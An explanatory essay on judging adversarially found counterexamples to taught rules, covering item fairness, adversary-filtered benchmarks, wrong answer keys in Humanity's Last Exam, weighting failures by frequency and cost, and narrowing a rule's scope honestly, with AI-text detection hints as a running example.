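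The networks also started with no knowledge, since even the words were artificial. People bring background knowledge, so someone who has read only that employees needn't file a tax return may still know that landlords must. Nobody can list everything a person knows, so an investigator can't decide whether an item is fair by comparing it with the explanations. A better test is to give the item to people who haven't seen the explanations, with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy. The result may depend on who they are, because an item about web certificates may be fair for a security specialist but not for a first-time internet user.

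A second difference is that Geiger and colleagues were judging the learner, whereas we are judging the teaching. If the explanations omitted an exception that recipients needed, the fault lies with the explainer, and it is the kind of fault the investigator is looking for. An item is unfair to the explainer only if no explanation could have helped, for example because the item lacks the information needed to answer it.

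### Items built against one target

A comparison between two explainers can be unfair even if each test item is fair. Suppose an investigator searches for items that mislead people who use explainer A, then gives the same items to people who use explainer B. If the second group does better, B may be the better explainer, or it may have an advantage because the investigator searched only for A's weaknesses.

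Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with 18 language models and four datasets. They chose one model as the adversary and trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations of the items. They removed the items that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until it removed few further items. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining items. They did the same with each of the other models as the adversary.

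The remaining items were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset with three possible answers, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. When the researchers tested a model on items filtered with that same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The items people wrote for *Adversarial NLI* showed a similar pattern. In the last two rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, while the model the writers had been trying to fool did markedly worse.

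Later studies suggest that the damage can be limited. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two Google models both scored below 70% on each. The tasks were also hard for other models of the time. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%, on an average that gives extra weight to low scores. *RankJudge* (2026) tests how well language models judge conversations, and compares conversations generated by GPT-5.5 with ones generated by Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of generator biased the result for the generator itself but hardly changed the ranking of the other models. The *RankJudge* result doesn't contradict Phang and colleagues, because generating an item isn't the same as being its target.

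Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard the items are. For explainers, this means that a search against one can show where it fails but not whether it is worse than another. To compare two explainers, an investigator should search equally hard against both or use a representative sample.

### Five questions about a confirmed item

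| Question | Evidence | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item, or something like it, occur in use? | Logs, representative samples, incident reports, and tools that produce such items | It loses weight, and has almost none if nobody would gain from making one |
| Would informed judges agree on the answer without knowing the taught rule? | Independent judgements, or a record of how someone made the item | Disqualified |
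| Could a careful person reach the answer from the item itself? | The accuracy of specialists, or of people with plenty of time and no explanations | Disqualified as evidence of lower accuracy |
| Does it fall where the explanation implied that its advice holds? | A scope written before the search, and recipients' views on where the advice applies | It loses weight, unless recipients use the advice there anyway |
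| Does the failure extend to similar items? | New versions of the item, tested on new people | It loses weight |

The question about judges is needed even though confirmation already requires a settled answer, because a search for failures tends to collect items whose recorded answers are wrong. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 draft questions have a wrong recorded answer, and that the people or models tested fail on 10% of the sound questions. They will fail on 970 sound questions and appear to fail on nearly all 300 flawed ones, so flawed questions will make up about 24% of the recorded failures. Retesting doesn't help, because correct answers to the flawed questions will be marked wrong again.

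Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for AI models, shows how serious this can be. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and offered $500,000 in prizes for good ones (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About 13,000 questions passed this stage and went to expert reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

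The company FutureHouse later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, which FutureHouse blamed on the incentives used to collect the questions. According to an update to the same post, a check by Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, found an error rate of 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam.

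Errors in the recorded answers are especially misleading in a test of explanations. If people learned the right answer from the explanations but the recorded answer is wrong, they will seem to make more errors than people who never saw the explanations, and the case will look like a confirmed counterexample even though the explanations worked.

An ambiguous question can cause the same trouble. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) examines 15 exam questions that all 60 models got wrong. Most of these questions asked for the most appropriate answer rather than an objectively correct one. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger adversaries left more items on which human annotators had disagreed. They couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

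Independent judges, like those in the protocol for writers, can catch many of these items. Investigators can keep the unsettled ones in a separate group and note why each is in doubt, as Zhai and colleagues did, in case someone can resolve them later.

An investigator could test whether a failure extends to similar items by writing 20 versions that keep the cue and the correct answer but change the topic and wording. If the explanations make people worse on 15 of them, the original represents a kind of item on which the rule fails. If the explanations make people worse on only two, something peculiar to the original probably caused the errors.

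### Five texts for the text-detection explainer

Suppose testers report five failures of the text-detection hints. In each case, people with hints gave the recorded answer less often than people without them. The texts are invented.

| Text | Recorded answer | Main problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant writer's carefully edited post comparing two job offers | Human | None | Counts fully |
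| A post about a broken laptop, by an AI told to include typos | AI | Its future frequency is uncertain | Counts, with a range of weights |
| A friend's imitation of a chatbot, written at the tester's request | Human | Hardly anyone writes such posts | Almost no weight |
| A post that a person began and an AI finished | AI | Judges may disagree on the answer | Disqualified |
| "Has anyone taken this course? Was it worth it?" | AI | Nobody could tell who wrote it | Disqualified |

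**The grant writer's post.** Careful writers often post online, and a reader who judges by polish will mistake some of them for AI. One sample hint that Shu and colleagues gave the models writing the first hints pointed to em dashes in a polished post. But people use em dashes too, and language models learned to write from human text, as the Wikipedia guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) points out. To be sure that a person wrote the post, an investigator could choose one from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as Shu and colleagues did for their human texts. Even a careful reader may not be able to tell that the author is human, so the investigator should check how well people judge the post without hints. If they do well, and the hints mislead people about other polished posts too, the developer has a real failure to fix.

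The AI post with typos is disguised, but some disguise was always part of the task, because the model that wrote Shu and colleagues' AI posts already had instructions to avoid familiar signs of AI. This weakens the objection, which the developer might raise, that nobody designed the hints for disguised text. People can also detect disguised text, since frequent users of AI in the study by Russell and colleagues recognised most articles that a model had written to evade them.

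The imitation post may still be useful for testing whether readers go by polish. But it does little to show how often the hints do harm, and the grant writer's post shows the same weakness in a form people actually meet.

Judges could know exactly who wrote each sentence of the shared post and still disagree, because the only possible answers are "human" and "AI". The post also falls outside the hints' scope, since Shu and colleagues told participants that each text came either from a person or from an AI. Posts like this may well be common, so the developer might want to change the question to "Did an AI write any of this?" That would be a new task requiring its own explanations and tests.

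A person and an AI could easily write the two short questions in exactly the same words. Suppose people wrote 100 copies and AI wrote 100, and a hint raises the share of readers who answer "human" from 50% to 80%. Accuracy on the AI copies falls from 50% to 20%, but accuracy on the human copies rises from 50% to 80%, so average accuracy stays at 50%. A tester who picked only AI copies would report a 30-point loss and miss the equal gain on the human copies. The hint could still do harm by making readers sure of an answer that nobody could know. An investigator can test for that separately by letting readers answer "can't tell".

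Longer posts can have this problem too. Shu and colleagues describe an AI-written post whose narrator is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. This phrase could fit a hint that neatly balanced contrasts suggest AI, or a hint that informal emotive language suggests a person. Both descriptions are accurate, so the phrase by itself is weak evidence either way.

### Frequency, added error and cost

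A developer who has several real failures to fix needs to know which matter most. A simple measure is

weight = frequency × added error × cost

Frequency is how often people meet that kind of item, added error is how much the explanations raise the error rate on it, and cost is the average loss from one error. This table compares two failures of the padlock rule, using invented numbers.

| | Phishing page with a padlock | Honest club page without one |
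|---|---|---|
| Frequency per 10,000 decisions | 2 | 500 |
| Added error | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cost of one error | $5,000 | $2 |
| Weight per 10,000 decisions | $4,000 | $300 |

The explanations cause about 150 extra errors on the club pages and fewer than one on the phishing pages, but the total harm from the phishing pages is about 13 times as large. The club pages would account for more harm only if a successful phishing page cost its victim less than $375.

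The frequency of a rare item is hard to estimate. If a random sample of 1,000 decisions contained no phishing pages of this kind, the true frequency could still plausibly be as high as 30 in 10,000, which would raise the weight to $60,000. The losses from errors can be uncertain too, and they may fall on different people. If a teacher uses the text-detection hints, a false accusation harms the student, while a missed AI essay may harm the teacher or the school. Adding up these losses requires a judgement about how much each party's losses count, and the investigator should state that judgement openly.

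### When people exploit the rule

The formula works best when an item's frequency doesn't depend on the rule, but it often does. For example, criminals put padlock icons on phishing pages because visitors trust the icon.

Something similar has happened with the signs of AI writing that volunteers at Wikipedia listed to help editors find AI text. In August 2025, Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) advised readers to paste the whole list into a chatbot and tell it to avoid everything on it. By January 2026, a plugin did this for Claude Code, according to Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026). A version of the tool, Siqi Chen's *Humanizer*, now comes installed by default with the AI agent Hermes. Many users may only want better prose, but their text still loses the listed signs. In Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, the volunteers ask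 people not to fix only the signs, since that could make AI text harder to detect.

These tools show that people disguise AI text, but not how much of it they disguise. A count from last year would probably be too low now, and a count from today might soon be too low as well, because authors gain more by faking a cue as readers rely on it more.

An investigator can instead ask who would benefit from an item and how much effort it would take to make. To estimate the effort, the investigator can give a tester the published explanations and an hour to produce items that defeat them. If the tester succeeds easily, the investigator should calculate the weight twice, using the trick's current frequency and then the frequency expected if everyone who stood to gain used it. For the post with typos, these frequencies might be 1% and 60% of AI posts, which would make the second weight 60 times the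 first. The developer could then decide whether to act before the trick spreads.

### Narrowing the rule after it fails

Dismissing real counterexamples as contrived is as serious a mistake as accepting contrived ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a version of the first mistake in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which a class discusses a formula about solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube fits, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle does not, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the formula replies that the hollow cube is a monster and not a proper solid of the kind they meant. Lakatos called this move *monster-barring*, and it saves the formula only by changing which objects the formula covers.

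The developer of the text-detection explainer could do the same. They might respond to the grant writer's post by saying that the hints were only ever for casual writers, and to the typos by saying that the hints were only for AI text in its natural style. Both replies sound reasonable and protect the rule's reputation, but they don't protect anyone else, because the people using the hints haven't heard them and will go on judging grant writers by their polish.

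The remedy is to write down the rule's scope before the search begins. For the text-detection hints, it might read: "English social-media posts of 50 to 250 words, each written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI, including an AI told to hide its style." This prevents the developer from later excluding the typos and the investigator from later counting the shared post or the two short questions. The Wikipedia guide is a good example. The passage that FlowingData quotes describes the signs as specific to Wikipedia and cautions that some may not apply elsewhere, so a Reddit post on which the signs fail is weak evidence against the guide.

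A search can also reveal that the original scope was too wide. Lakatos thought that a mathematician should find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and add the missing condition to the theorem. A developer can similarly narrow a rule honestly by stating the new limit in the explanation and keeping the old failure on record. But recipients must be able to apply the limit. "This advice doesn't apply to professional writers" is little use to a reader who can't tell whether the author is a professional. New recipients should therefore judge some items outside the limit, to test whether they stop using the rule there.

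### Searching again after a repair

A repaired explainer may teach a different rule that fails on different cases. Suppose the developer adds the hint "Remember that some people write this carefully too." Readers may stop accusing grant writers of using AI and start mistaking polished AI posts for human writing. Retesting the old failing items won't reveal this, because people wrote all of them. The investigator has to infer the rule again, search for failures at least as hard as before, and test any they find on new recipients.

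The old items can show whether the developer has fixed the original problem, but they will probably exaggerate the overall improvement. The investigator picked them because the old explainer did badly on them, so another explainer with just as many faults might look better because it fails on different items. A fairer comparison would test both versions on new items of the same kinds and on a representative sample.

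A determined investigator will probably find some failure in every search, so the developer also needs a rule for when to stop. They could agree in advance on how much effort each search will take and how much total weight of failures they will tolerate. If a search with the agreed effort finds less than that, the developer can release the explainer, and repeat the search when the items people face change or someone finds a new way to exploit the cue.
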